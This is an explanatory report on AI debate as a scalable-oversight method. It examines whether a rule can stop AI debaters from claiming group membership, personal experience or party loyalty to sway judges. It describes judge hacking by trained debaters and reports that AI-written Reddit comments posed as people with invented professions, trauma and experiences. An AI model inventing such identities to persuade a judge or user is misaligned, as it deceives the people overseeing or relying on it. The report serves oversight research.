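# Identity-neutral persona rules for AI debaters and how far they can be enforced

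## What is AI debate, and why does a debater's claimed identity matter?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two AI debaters argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Researchers study debate as one approach to *scalable oversight*, the problem of checking the work of systems that know more than their checkers.

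Most experiments so far have used questions with a known answer, such as what happens in a story or whether a medical claim is true. On political and moral questions, a debater can also win by posing as a member of the judge's own group, such as a fellow veteran or a loyal voter for the same party. An identity-neutral rule would forbid a debater to claim group membership, personal experience or partisan loyalty, but would not restrict the rest of its argument. No published experiment seems to have tried such a rule on AI debaters, so the arguments for and against it rely on evidence from related settings.

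### How a debate runs

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe debate as a game. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

In this first version, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Later experimenters have mostly assigned the sides, giving one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. In this report, "debater" means a system with an assigned side.

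The trouble with identity starts with the debaters' reward. Let *p* be the probability that the judge picks debater A. A's expected reward is *p* and B's is 1 − *p*. These always add up to one, so the game is constant-sum, meaning that A can gain only what B loses. Truth affects the reward only through the judge's decision. Training therefore pushes both debaters towards whatever persuades the judge, whether that is sound arguments or something else.

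Irving and colleagues proposed debate because people cannot always evaluate an AI system's answers on their own. People can train a system by demonstrating a task, or by grading its attempts at tasks they cannot do themselves, but some answers are too complicated to grade or may have flaws too subtle for a person to spot. In a debate, a second AI system can point out a flaw and the first can reply, which narrows the dispute until it reaches something the judge can settle unaided. In their example, one debater proposes a holiday in Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never has to survey every fact about either place. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in this game, which Irving and colleagues present as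 an empirical hypothesis.

They also gave a theoretical argument by analogy. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computation can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge that grades answers directly can handle only problems in NP, a class that most computer scientists believe to be much smaller. The judge in that proof, though, is an algorithm chosen to suit the problem, so it has no political party or old regiment that a debater could claim to share.

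In the one experiment that Irving and colleagues ran, two agents argued over which handwritten digit an image showed. Between them, they revealed six pixels to an image classifier that could not see the rest. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on six random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate. The agents could choose misleading pixels but could not invent any. Irving and colleagues treat this as a general condition for debate, which works only if debaters cannot lie about the context they reveal. Nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden, and the same is true of a debater's life story.

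Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Experimenters commonly give the adviser the wrong answer half of the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) compared the two formats by having AI experts who could read a science-fiction story argue about it, in pairs or alone, before judges who could not read it. On problems from code, logic and mathematics, the research post *When does debate help a weak judge?* reported that full consultancy led to false agreement at a much higher rate than debate did. If a consultant claims to be a veteran, only the judge can object, whereas a debater who makes the same claim also faces an opponent with good reason to object.

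### Questions without an answer key

The experiments above use questions with known answers, so researchers can score the judge's verdicts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, explain why debate research mostly uses such questions. People hold their strongest prior beliefs on politically polarised topics, but those topics often lack an objective answer to score against. If a debate changed opinions on one of them, that would show that it had persuaded people, but not that their judgment had improved. Irving and colleagues (2018) had a similar worry, that someone could easily believe debate works for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

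Many policy disputes involve both facts and values. An auditor can find out whether closing a military base saves money, but an experimenter can't look up whether the saving is worth the jobs lost in the nearby town. This makes it harder to tell whether a debater's claimed identity swayed the judge. When a question has an answer key, experimenters can detect a rhetorical trick because accuracy falls when debaters use it. Without an answer key, the verdict alone doesn't show whether the judge weighed the arguments or voted for the speaker. Experimenters can still test for this by keeping the argument the same, changing the speaker, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

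In an invented debate about whether Congress should close half-empty military bases, the judge is a retired sergeant who votes Republican. The first debater has the "yes" side and writes, "I would close them. The army pays to heat and guard buildings it no longer uses, and that money could go to training." The second replies that closing a base removes the town's largest employer, and that the army may never get the land back. In another version of the debate, the first debater opens with "As a veteran and lifelong conservative, I would close them," and every word after that is the same.

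If the sergeant says no to the first version and yes to the second, those six words changed the answer. They make up an *identity claim*, a first-person statement that the speaker belongs to a group, has lived through something or is loyal to a party. This claim can influence a judge in at least two ways. "Veteran" is an *in-group signal*, which marks the speaker as a member of the judge's own group. It would have less effect on a judge who had never served. "Lifelong conservative" is a *party cue*, information that links a speaker or a position to a political party and that a judge may use in place of the argument. (An American reader will take "conservative" to mean Republican.) A party cue doesn't need an identity claim. "Most Republicans in Congress support the closures" is also a party cue, with the advantage that someone can check it.

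Winning in this way is a form of *judge hacking*, in which the debater wins by exploiting a systematic error in the judge rather than by being right. Carro and colleagues use the term for AI systems that learn to exploit people's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases. They note that debaters trained by reinforcement learning against a weaker AI judge have already learned to hack that judge.

One could object that the sergeant is being sensible, because those six words are useful evidence when they come from a human speaker. A veteran has probably seen the empty barracks. A conservative who wants to shrink the army's estate may be disagreeing with his own side, which makes his opinion more informative. And a voter with little time can reasonably follow a party whose values he shares.

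None of this carries over to an AI debater. It has not served, it has never voted, and it argues for closure because an experimenter gave it that side. Had it drawn the other side, it could have opened with the same six words and gone on to defend the bases. In terms of probability, the judge should multiply the odds that closure is right by the ratio

P(the debater says this | closure is right) ÷ P(the debater says this | closure is wrong).

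A debater that picks its identity to suit the judge will make the same claim whether its answer is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is one and the judge's odds should not change. If debaters with weak cases make such claims more often, the ratio drops below one and the claim should count slightly against the debater. An AI's claim to have lived a human life is false and is no evidence for the answer it accompanies, but it may still sway the judge. Some readers will not know that they are reading a machine, as in a field experiment on Reddit where AI models wrote comments while posing as people. Others will know, and may still come away with the impression that conservatives can support closing bases.

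The opponent can simply reply that the other debater is a program and has served nowhere. If it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", this lie should be among the easiest to refute. I expect this to be true of the bare claim, at least before an attentive judge.

Details are harder to rebut. If the debater adds that its old unit heated three empty barracks every winter, no one can check that against a record. The rebuttal also uses up limited space. Carro and colleagues, for example, asked their debaters to stay within 100 words a turn. Irving and colleagues foresaw a related problem, that a judge may keep believing an emotionally convincing point after the opponent has shown that the same speaker's other point was misleading. The opponent can more easily reply by claiming military service of its own. If the first claim raised *p*, the constant-sum reward favours making this second claim.

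### Judges who arrive with beliefs

Two studies of debate measured the judges' prior beliefs. They show how well debate works when the judge does not start out neutral, though neither is about identity claims.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Across the two topics, judges were 4 to 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, which uses a single adviser. On the COVID-19 claims, their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over a consultancy. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to about 56%. Sceptical judges improved under both formats, and the 4.7-point advantage they got from debate could be due to chance.

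Rahman and colleagues also tested a situation close to the one an identity-neutral rule is meant for. They gave AI judges personas built from real participants, including their age, politics, religion and beliefs about COVID-19. In one condition, they also showed the persona to the debaters and told them to use it to their advantage. Those judges reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 77.3% when the debaters knew nothing about them, so knowing the judge's persona did not visibly reduce accuracy. But both debaters had the same information, both had sources to cite, and the judge was GPT-4o with an assigned persona. These conditions are quite different from a human judging a question of value.

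Their analysis of tactics is mildly reassuring too. In the debates before human judges, debaters relied most on conflicting evidence and seldom tried to build rapport or tell stories. But they did not know who was judging them, and they had been asked to use a scholarly tone.

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments about which most people have only weak beliefs, such as nuclear fusion and exascale computing, and collected 507 human judgments. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Results were mixed when AI models were the judges. When the researchers gave the models no prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and most of the others showed no reliable change.

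In the same study, Carro and colleagues also tested majority voting, which Irving and colleagues had suggested as one remedy for *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. Pooling several people's verdicts raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5% under a simple vote, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by each judge's confidence. Letting the judges discuss their verdicts afterwards did not raise accuracy further. No voting scheme produced a significant gain among AI judges, and when most of a panel shared a wrong belief, voting tended to preserve the error.

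That last result applies to identity claims only by inference. Voting cancels errors that point in different directions. "As a lifelong conservative" might win over some members of a politically mixed jury and put off others, so the effects would partly offset each other. They would not offset each other in a jury of twelve conservatives, and a debater that knows the jury's make-up can choose its identity claim to suit.

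Neither study's instructions restricted identity claims, so a debater could have opened with "as a nurse" without breaking an explicit ban. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to use "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric" and to remember that winning was the primary objective, but did not tell them the judges' beliefs. Rahman and colleagues ranked winning above "absolute honesty". Their standard debater prompt warned that the judge would deduct points for unsupported claims or misrepresented evidence, which was the closest it came to a limit. The accuracy figures from both studies therefore describe debate without an identity rule.

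## What exactly would an identity-neutral rule forbid?

Rahman and colleagues warned their debaters against unsupported claims, but that warning doesn't settle whether "as a nurse" is one. A rule about identity has to name what it covers. One possible text is:

> A debater must not say or imply, in its own voice, that it (a) belongs to any group of people; (b) has lived through, witnessed or felt something; or (c) supports or is loyal to a party, candidate or political movement. It may argue its assigned side with any evidence. It may report other people's experience if it names a source the judge can check. It may say that it is an AI system and describe how it prepared its argument.

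The permissions are there because the three clauses, read literally, would also catch some harmless sentences.

### The three clauses

Clause (a) covers "any group of people" because a list would leave gaps. The usual protected traits, such as race, religion and sex, do not include "veteran", "gun owner" or "small-town shopkeeper", and those may be the most useful identities to claim before a retired sergeant. Such a broad clause would stop human speakers from saying many true things, but an AI debater belongs to no human group, so it loses almost nothing. Its origin is a borderline case. A model from a Californian company can truthfully say where it comes from, but clause (a) should forbid "as an American system", because the phrase could lead the judge to treat a company's address as a nationality.

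Clause (b) needs more care, because an AI debater has a short history. "I checked the army's budget tables" may be true, and an experimenter can confirm it from the logs, but "I watched the mill close" can't be. The clause includes "felt" to cover sentences such as "it breaks my heart to see these towns empty", which describe no event but still present the speaker as someone with a human stake.

Clause (c) forbids debaters from claiming loyalty to a party or movement, but lets them argue positions associated with one. A debater with the "yes" side has to write that Congress should close the bases, which many readers will associate with a party, but it can't write "I have always stood with Republicans on this". The clause includes movements because "as an environmentalist" can sway a judge in the same way as a party label.

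### How far the rule reaches

Without the words "or imply", the rule would cover only explicit claims. It would be easy to check, since two readers would nearly always agree on whether a text contains "as a veteran". But a debater could still write, "When the barracks emptied out, you could hear the heating run all night." That sentence doesn't use "I", but it reads as the memory of someone who was there.

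Keeping "or imply" extends the rule to anything that a reasonable reader would take as a claim about the speaker. Applying it then requires judgment, and the result depends on what the checker asks. "Which group do you think the author belongs to?" is a bad question because people will guess from almost anything. A better one is "Does the author present itself as a member of a group, as having lived through something, or as loyal to a party?" An experimenter could put that question to several readers with different politics and count a violation when most of them say yes. Researchers who code persuasive texts for identity claims have to make a similar judgment.

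A still wider rule would forbid every identity signal, including dialect, vocabulary, tone and choice of examples. Some information theory shows what is wrong with it. Let *G* be the group that a reader assigns to the speaker, *T* the text and *S* the side it argues for. The rule would require

I(*G*; *T*) = 0,

where I, the mutual information, measures how much the text tells us on average about the reader's guess. But a debater's text reveals its side, and readers associate sides with groups. Someone who reads an argument for lower taxes will think it more likely that a Republican wrote it. So

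I(*G*; *T*) ≥ I(*G*; *S*) > 0,

and a debater could comply only by hiding which side it was on.

A weaker rule would forbid only the signals that go beyond the side itself, so that I(*G*; *T* | *S*) = 0, but it would still restrict what a debater can argue. For example, one argument for closing bases is that government wastes money, and another is that the military budget crowds out schools. Both support the same answer, but readers will picture different speakers. A debater would have to drop both and keep only arguments that readers associate equally with every group. To avoid this, the draft forbids only what a reasonable reader would take as a claim.

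### Ten hard cases

The table applies each version of the rule to ten borderline cases. The middle column is the one that matters for the draft.

| What the debater writes | Explicit claims only | Reasonable reader | Any signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We Americans have heated these buildings long enough" | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| "As an accountant, I read these figures differently" | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
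| "Anyone who has raised children knows that changing schools is hard" | Allow | Forbid | Forbid |
| A veteran's words, with a source | Allow | Allow | Forbid |
| "The Republican platform backs the closures" | Allow | Allow | Forbid |
| "As an AI I have no party" | Allow | Allow as disclosure, forbid as a credential | Doubtful |
| "Suppose I am a sergeant whose base closes in June" | Allow | Allow while the hypothesis stays visible | Forbid |
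| "You served, so you know what an empty barracks costs" | Allow | Allow, but a companion rule should forbid it | Forbid |
| An argument about what a group has lived through | Allow | Allow | Forbid |
| "Death tax" for "estate tax" | Allow | Usually allow | Forbid |

"We" is often harmless, as in "we can see from the table that costs rose". The test is whether the "we" could include a machine. "We Americans" could not, but the debater can make the same point by writing "American taxpayers have heated these buildings long enough". "As an accountant" claims both membership in a group and the experience that goes with it. The debater can instead write "an accountant would write off the buildings first", which an opponent can check against a textbook.

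In the sentence about raising children, the speaker never claims to be a parent but presents the point as something parents know, so most readers will assume the speaker is one. The sentence also makes it awkward for a judge without children to disagree. A debater with good evidence about children who change schools can cite that evidence instead.

Quoting a veteran is reported testimony, and the draft allows it however much or little it adds to an argument. The source requirement is the main safeguard, because without it a debater could invent a veteran and attribute the forbidden sentence to that person. The debater also can't claim to share the quoted person's identity, for example by adding "and those of us who served know he is right".

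The draft lets a debater cite a party's endorsement, although it is a party cue, because the judge can check it and it describes someone other than the speaker. The endorsement can also be relevant, for instance if the question is whether Congress will pass the closures. An experimenter who wants to remove all party cues needs a separate rule about content.

The statement "As an AI I have no party" is true, and it helps a judge who has mistaken the debater for a person. Adding "so you can trust me to be fair" is a problem, because having no party doesn't make an assigned advocate impartial, and the line may appeal to a judge who dislikes both parties. The experimenter can make such statements unnecessary by telling the judge beforehand that both debaters are AI systems with assigned sides.

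The hypothetical sergeant is acceptable if the reader can tell he is hypothetical. After four sentences of "I pack up the house, I tell my daughter", a hurried judge may forget the word "suppose". Writing "suppose a sergeant" and staying in the third person avoids this problem without weakening the argument.

Remarks about the judge's own group fall outside all three clauses, because they describe the judge and not the speaker. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, has a separate rule for a related problem. The October 2025 edition bars content designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups (OpenAI, 2025). One of its examples shows how fine the line is between allowed and forbidden replies. A 41-year-old father of two girls asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The approved reply declines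 to tailor its persuasion to him, but then suggests points that might interest him "as a parent with young daughters". A companion rule for debates could forbid debaters from addressing the judge as a member of a group, but still let them discuss how a policy affects that group.

The strongest reason not to forbid every signal of identity is that some debates are about a group's experience. Suppose the question is whether Congress should compensate Black veterans whom lenders turned away after the Second World War. The "yes" side has to describe what happened to those men, and some judges will guess that the speaker is Black. A rule that forbade this would prevent that side from making its case. Terms like "death tax," which opponents of the estate tax prefer, matter less. One such term rarely amounts to a claim of loyalty, though a text full of them might.

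### Existing rules of the same form

The closest precedent is the rule for trial lawyers, who, like debaters, argue one side before someone who has to decide. States adopt their own versions of the American Bar Association's model Rule 3.4, *Fairness to Opposing Party & Counsel* (2022). The Nebraska Judicial Branch's version forbids a lawyer at trial to "assert personal knowledge of facts in issue except when testifying as a witness" or to state a personal opinion on the justness of a cause or the credibility of a witness. New York's version, *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 22 § 1200.3.4*, puts the bans on asserting personal knowledge and stating personal opinions in separate clauses.

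The lawyers' ban on asserting personal knowledge matches much of clause (b). Their rule makes an exception for lawyers testifying as witnesses, but an AI debater can't testify, so its exception has to be for reported testimony instead. The lawyers' ban on stating personal opinions goes further than the draft, which would permit "I sincerely believe the bases should close". Arguably the draft should copy that ban, since a debater's professed sincerity is no better as evidence than its claimed identity.

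The lawyers' rule is narrower in other respects. Where a lawyer grew up or which political party they belong to is usually not a fact in issue. Mentioning either might still break another part of the rule, which bars lawyers from alluding to matters they do not reasonably believe are relevant.

Enforcement carries over less well to AI debaters. Reporter's notes to Maine's version, *Me. R. Prof. Cond. 3.4*, mention professional discipline as well as sanctions from the judge hearing the case, including disqualification, exclusion of evidence and costs. An experimenter can imitate exclusion by deleting a sentence and disqualification by declaring the debate lost. But professional discipline can end a lawyer's career, and an AI debater faces nothing comparable unless training penalizes the violation.

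California's governor approved a law on AI systems that claim a profession on 11 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025). The state already prohibited terms that falsely imply a licence to practise a health profession, and the new law extends this to companies that develop or deploy AI. It also bans wording that "indicates or implies" that care or advice comes from a licensed human professional, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. The ban covers both what an AI product writes and its advertising, and each use counts as a separate violation.

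Hooper Lundy's *California’s AB 489 Signed into Law* (2025) explains that the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and that the relevant licensing boards enforce it. Developers and deployers face the same oversight as anyone else who falsely implies a licence, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025).

The words "indicates or implies" extend the law beyond explicit claims, at least for a small set of titles. The law puts the duty on the company. In debates, it would likewise make sense to put the duty on the experimenter, who chooses the prompt and the reward. But the law concerns only health care. It may not cover "As a nurse, I oppose this tax", because an argument about tax is neither care nor medical advice. It may also not cover "My own operation went well", which claims an experience rather than a licence.

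AI developers, including DeepMind with its earlier chatbot Sparrow, have written broader rules. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that its assistant "should not pretend to be human or have feelings" and described it as lacking "first-hand human experience". A sample reply to a question about presidents disclaims personal political beliefs. Together these passages come close to matching all three clauses of the draft.

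They are weaker than they look, though. Explicit instructions can override that edition's general principle against lying, but implied ones cannot. So a prompt that only tells a debater to win does not permit it to argue "as a veteran", while a prompt that tells it to play a conservative veteran might. The edition also does not count an invented statement as a lie when the user has no reasonable expectation of truth, as in satire. A debate judge expects one-sided advocacy but probably not an invented biography, and the document does not address that situation.

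OpenAI has since revised the document. The edition of 29 October 2026, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has five core values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarised as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions, found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged and listed "love humanity" among the cuts. The sentence about not pretending to be human seems to have been in the "love humanity" section, so it may have moved or disappeared. The general honesty value would still count against a debater that claimed to have served in the army.

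OpenAI itself enforces the Model Spec, mainly through training and testing. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a target, not a claim that its models already comply perfectly. In its own tests, OpenAI found overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those scores cover the whole Spec, so they don't measure compliance on identity claims specifically.

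Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) instead asks the company's model, Claude, to be honest and to avoid deceptive actions in general. A more specific clause, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, forbids Claude to deceive people into thinking they are talking with a person. Claude also may not deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another AI persona.

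This protects a judge who doesn't know that the debaters are machines more than one who does. A debater could admit to being an AI and still write "I have always stood with the unions" without breaking that clause, though that would go against the general demand for honesty. As with OpenAI, the developer enforces the rule. An experimenter who runs debates with either company's models gets some protection against false biographies, but would still have to state the rule in the prompt and check the transcripts.

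### What "neutral" can mean here

An identity-neutral rule may be less neutral than its name suggests. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that no AI system can fully achieve it, because neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone ranks equally highly, the middle of the political spectrum is also a position, and doing nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec similarly treats refusal to discuss a polarising topic as a form of agenda.

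Fisher and colleagues add that nobody can fully verify neutrality, because an action's effects are uncertain and its intent is hidden. Technical obstacles include biases in the training data and in the people who rate a model's answers. A model's output is also partly random, so a model that is neutral on average may still give a biased reply.

Some objections to neutrality don't apply to an identity-neutral rule, because each debater still argues for one side as hard as it can rather than taking a middle position. Others do apply. The rule assumes that an argument should count the same whoever makes it, which is contestable. Some people hold that those who live under a policy have a special authority to speak about it. An AI debater has no such authority, but the rule may still hamper a side whose case depends on personal testimony more than it hampers one that can rely on budget figures.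 Leaving out the speaker's identity isn't neutral in its effects either, since the judge may imagine a speaker.

Fisher and colleagues do not conclude that developers should give up. They borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. One of them, uniform neutrality, suits debate well. In their notation it requires

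*M*(*x* | *K*) ≈ *M*(*x* | *L*),

where *M* is the AI system, *x* is the question, and *K* and *L* are two sets of background information. For a debate, *K* could describe the retired sergeant and *L* a civilian who votes Democrat. The experimenter would give the debater the same question and side with each description, and compare what it writes. Because the output is partly random, this takes many runs, and the result is a degree of difference rather than a pass or a fail.

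"Neutral" can then mean just that the debater claims no human identity and that its argument changes little when only the judge's identity changes. The experimenter has to test both conditions, because a debater that opened every debate with "as a veteran" would pass the comparison across judges and still break clause (a).

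## How often do AI persuaders claim an identity, and does it sway judges?

An identity-neutral rule is worth the trouble only if debaters would otherwise claim identities and judges would respond to them. A field experiment on Reddit left a large body of text that can be used to estimate how often AI systems make such claims. The evidence on whether the claims work is more scattered. It comes from psychology experiments, tests of language models and studies of elections, and none of it isolates the effect of an AI debater's identity claim on a human judge.

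### The Zurich experiment

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. A poster who reconsiders awards the persuasive reply a "delta". The forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge some part of the posted view, so researchers can treat each one as an attempt at persuasion and each delta as a success.

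Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there without telling the forum. According to the team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they randomly assigned posts to three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalisation condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the team used a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas.

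For each post, the models wrote 16 candidate replies. An AI judge compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted the winner after a delay of ten minutes to three hours.

Posters gave deltas to 18% of the personalised replies (95% confidence interval 13% to 25%), 17% of the generic ones (12% to 23%) and 9% of the community-aligned ones (5% to 14%). The rate for human replies was 3%. These figures cover 478 posts and exclude those that later disappeared from the forum. During the experiment, no user publicly voiced a suspicion that the comments came from an AI.

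The knockout stage resembles debate training in one respect, which is that a judge's preferences decide what survives. Even a slight preference for identity claims would add up over the rounds. Suppose that a share *q* of the drafts contain such a claim, and that the AI judge picks the draft with the claim 60% of the time when it meets one without. After one round the share becomes

*q*² + 2*q*(1 − *q*) × 0.6.

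In a hypothetical example, four rounds of selection narrow 16 drafts to one. The share of drafts claiming an identity rises from 20% to 23%, 27%, 31% and finally 35%, although nobody asked the models to claim one. Measuring the real shares would require the losing drafts as well as the winners.

### How many replies claimed an identity

The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025 and, with Reddit's permission, released an archive of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to label 1,532 of the comments. The table shows the most relevant labels, and a comment can have several.

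| What the comment contains | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A first-person claim to a social, professional or experiential identity ("identity adoption") | 657 | 42.9% |
| A reference to the other person's identity ("identity targeting") | 707 | 46.1% |
| An appeal to the speaker's own experience ("experiential authority") | 991 | 64.7% |
| An appeal to outside sources, such as laws or research | 1,146 | 74.8% |
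| An appeal to formal training or expertise ("credentials") | 59 | 3.9% |

Experiential authority appeared in 64.7% of comments and identity adoption in 42.9%. Both labels cover first-person claims that no AI system could truthfully make. Identity adoption requires the speaker to claim to be someone, such as a lawyer, an immigrant or a survivor, while experiential authority requires only a claim to have seen or done something. One comment includes the line "I've met construction workers who can break down complex social issues", which reports an experience without saying who is speaking. The same comment includes "I work in tech", a professional identity, so both labels can apply to one text. Still, going by the counts, at least 334 comments appealed to experience without adopting an identity.

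Some of the gap may come from the labelling. The model applied the two labels in separate passes. For identity, it was instructed not to infer anything that the text neither stated nor clearly implied. The instructions for authority had no such warning and defined experiential authority in a few words. Two of the published examples of experiential authority, one defending school detention and one about 25-year-olds who lack life skills, open without a first-person statement, though one may appear later in the comment.

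Clause (a) of the draft rule in the previous section forbids the first kind of claim, and clause (b) forbids the second. If the labels are right, at least 65% of these comments would have broken the rule. There is no matching figure for clause (c), on party loyalty, because Jaidka and Ahmed also counted comments that mentioned the other person's political affiliation and did not report separately how often the AI claimed one for itself.

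The accounts sometimes claimed professions, but the low figure for credentials shows that they seldom cited formal training. A narrower rule that banned only false professional licences, like California's law on health care, would not have covered most of the claims in this archive.

It is harder to say how far to trust the 42.9%. Jaidka and Ahmed reviewed 50 comments that the model had labelled as containing identity content and 50 that it had not, and found no systematic errors. They gave no error count and no measure of agreement between independent readers. Even with no errors in 50 cases, the error rate could still be as high as about 6%, which here would put the true share anywhere from about 40% to 46%. A bigger worry than sampling error is that a reader who classifies identity claims the same way as the model won't notice the cases that both miss. They tested their labels for cognitive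 biases much more strictly. Two annotators checked 400 of those and agreed well beyond chance (a kappa of 0.835, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The main finding is that identity claims were common, and a margin of a few points hardly affects it. The AI comments also seem to have made such claims more often than people do. In earlier studies of the same forum, most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority of any kind. Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the AI comments with human replies in the same threads, so differences in topic could explain part of the apparent gap.

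The claims also passed human review. According to the Zurich abstract, a researcher read every comment before it was posted to check that nothing harmful or unethical appeared. Forum users later objected to content this review had allowed, including invented professions and invented trauma. A reviewer looking for harm in general can evidently approve a false biography, which is a reason to name identity claims explicitly in a rule.

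The rate may not carry over to AI debaters. These accounts were posing as people, which gave them a reason to invent a past, and at least some of the models were told to disregard ethical concerns. A debate judge, by contrast, usually knows that the speakers are AI systems. The models also date from 2024, and later ones may behave differently. Even so, models selected for persuasiveness often made such claims when nothing stopped them, and that finding does carry over.

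### Why the Reddit data cannot show that the claims worked

The data do not show that claimed identities made the AI replies more persuasive, even though the replies were full of them and, in the best condition, won deltas about six times as often as human replies did.

To begin with, the archive does not record which model wrote a comment or which condition it came from. It also covers a different set of comments from the one behind the success rates. Jaidka and Ahmed coded 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads, whereas the Zurich team calculated its rates from 478 posts. And the AI replies differed from human replies in many other ways. Each was the best of 16 drafts, as ranked by the AI judge, and three quarters of them cited outside sources. (Dense information can persuade without any claimed identity, which matters for the cost of the rule.)

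Matching each comment to its delta would help show whether identity claims sway judges, but it would not settle the question. A model is more likely to write "as a survivor" under a post about trauma than under one about tax, and people who post about trauma may award deltas more or less readily regardless of any identity claim. To separate the effect of the claim from that of the topic, an experimenter would have to write the same reply with and without the claim and randomly assign each poster to one version.

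The experiment hints that identity claims may not work mainly by matching the reader's group. If they did, one might expect a model that knows the reader's group to do clearly better. But telling the models who the poster was raised the success rate only from 16.8% to 18.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. When Rahman and colleagues showed AI debaters the judge's persona, accuracy also hardly changed. However, the generic models could invent identities too, and a post about a divorce or a deployment often reveals a good deal about its author.

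### What a shared group does to people's answers

Psychologists have studied a cleaner version of the question by changing the group and keeping the content the same. The method goes back to Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s asked people which of three lines matched a fourth. The others in the room were working for Asch, and on some trials they all gave the same, plainly wrong answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) recount in *LLMs Trust Their Own* that the real participants went along about 32% of the time, and that this fell to about 5.5% when one other person gave the right answer.

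In 1990, Dominic Abrams and colleagues added group membership to this design. The lines were equally easy to see whichever group gave the answer, but Soffer and colleagues report that people conformed to the wrong answer 58% of the time when it came from their own group and 8% when it came from another group, compared with 32% when nobody's group was mentioned.

Knowt's *Abrams et al. (1990)*, a set of student notes, gives the 32% as the overall share of conforming answers, not as the result of a neutral condition. Asch found about the same rate without group labels, so 32% is still a fair benchmark, though Abrams and colleagues may not have measured it with a control group. The notes also report that the groups differed significantly only when people answered in public.

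If the notes are right about this, the result bears on how a judge should vote. *Social Influence and Group Identity* (Spears, 2021) compares two broad explanations for why people follow a group. Under *normative influence*, people go along to win approval or avoid disapproval, without necessarily changing their minds. Under *self-categorisation theory*, people trust members of their own group to have valid information, so the group can change what they privately believe. An answer that changes only in public suggests the first explanation. A retired sergeant who sends his verdict to an experimenter on a form has little approval to gain from an AI system that says it served, so the claim would have to sway him mainly by making him trust the system's information.

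That might make the effect weaker in debates than in Asch's room, but the questions also differ. Anyone can see which line is longer, but the sergeant can't tell by looking whether closing a base is right. Spears notes that social influence generally arises when people are uncertain what to believe, so a finding that people privately keep trusting their own eyes is weak evidence about how they judge questions like the sergeant's.

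Debate judges also have an advantage over Asch's participants, who faced a unanimous group. When one member dissented, the group lost most of its influence. A debate always includes a dissenter because the opponent argues the other side, so the sergeant hears someone disagree with the supposed veteran.

### The same test with language models as judges

Many debate experiments use a language model as the judge, so it matters whether models show the same pattern. Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on nine sets of questions with known answers. These ranged from a text version of Asch's lines to science exams and logic puzzles. Each model saw a question along with the same wrong answer from seven peers. The researchers varied what the prompt said about the groups the model and its peers belonged to.

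The study used three kinds of group. In the first, the model belonged to "Group Blue" and its peers to Group Blue or Group Green, labels with no further meaning. In the second, the peers were AI assistants or people. In the third, they came from the model's own family or another. Conformity was the share of trials in which the model gave up the answer it had chosen alone and adopted the peers' wrong one. The table shows conformity averaged over the three kinds of group, first when the models had to answer at once and then when they reasoned step by step.

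| Who gives the wrong answer | Answer at once | Reason first |
|---|---|---|
| Peers with no group label | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Peers from the model's own group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
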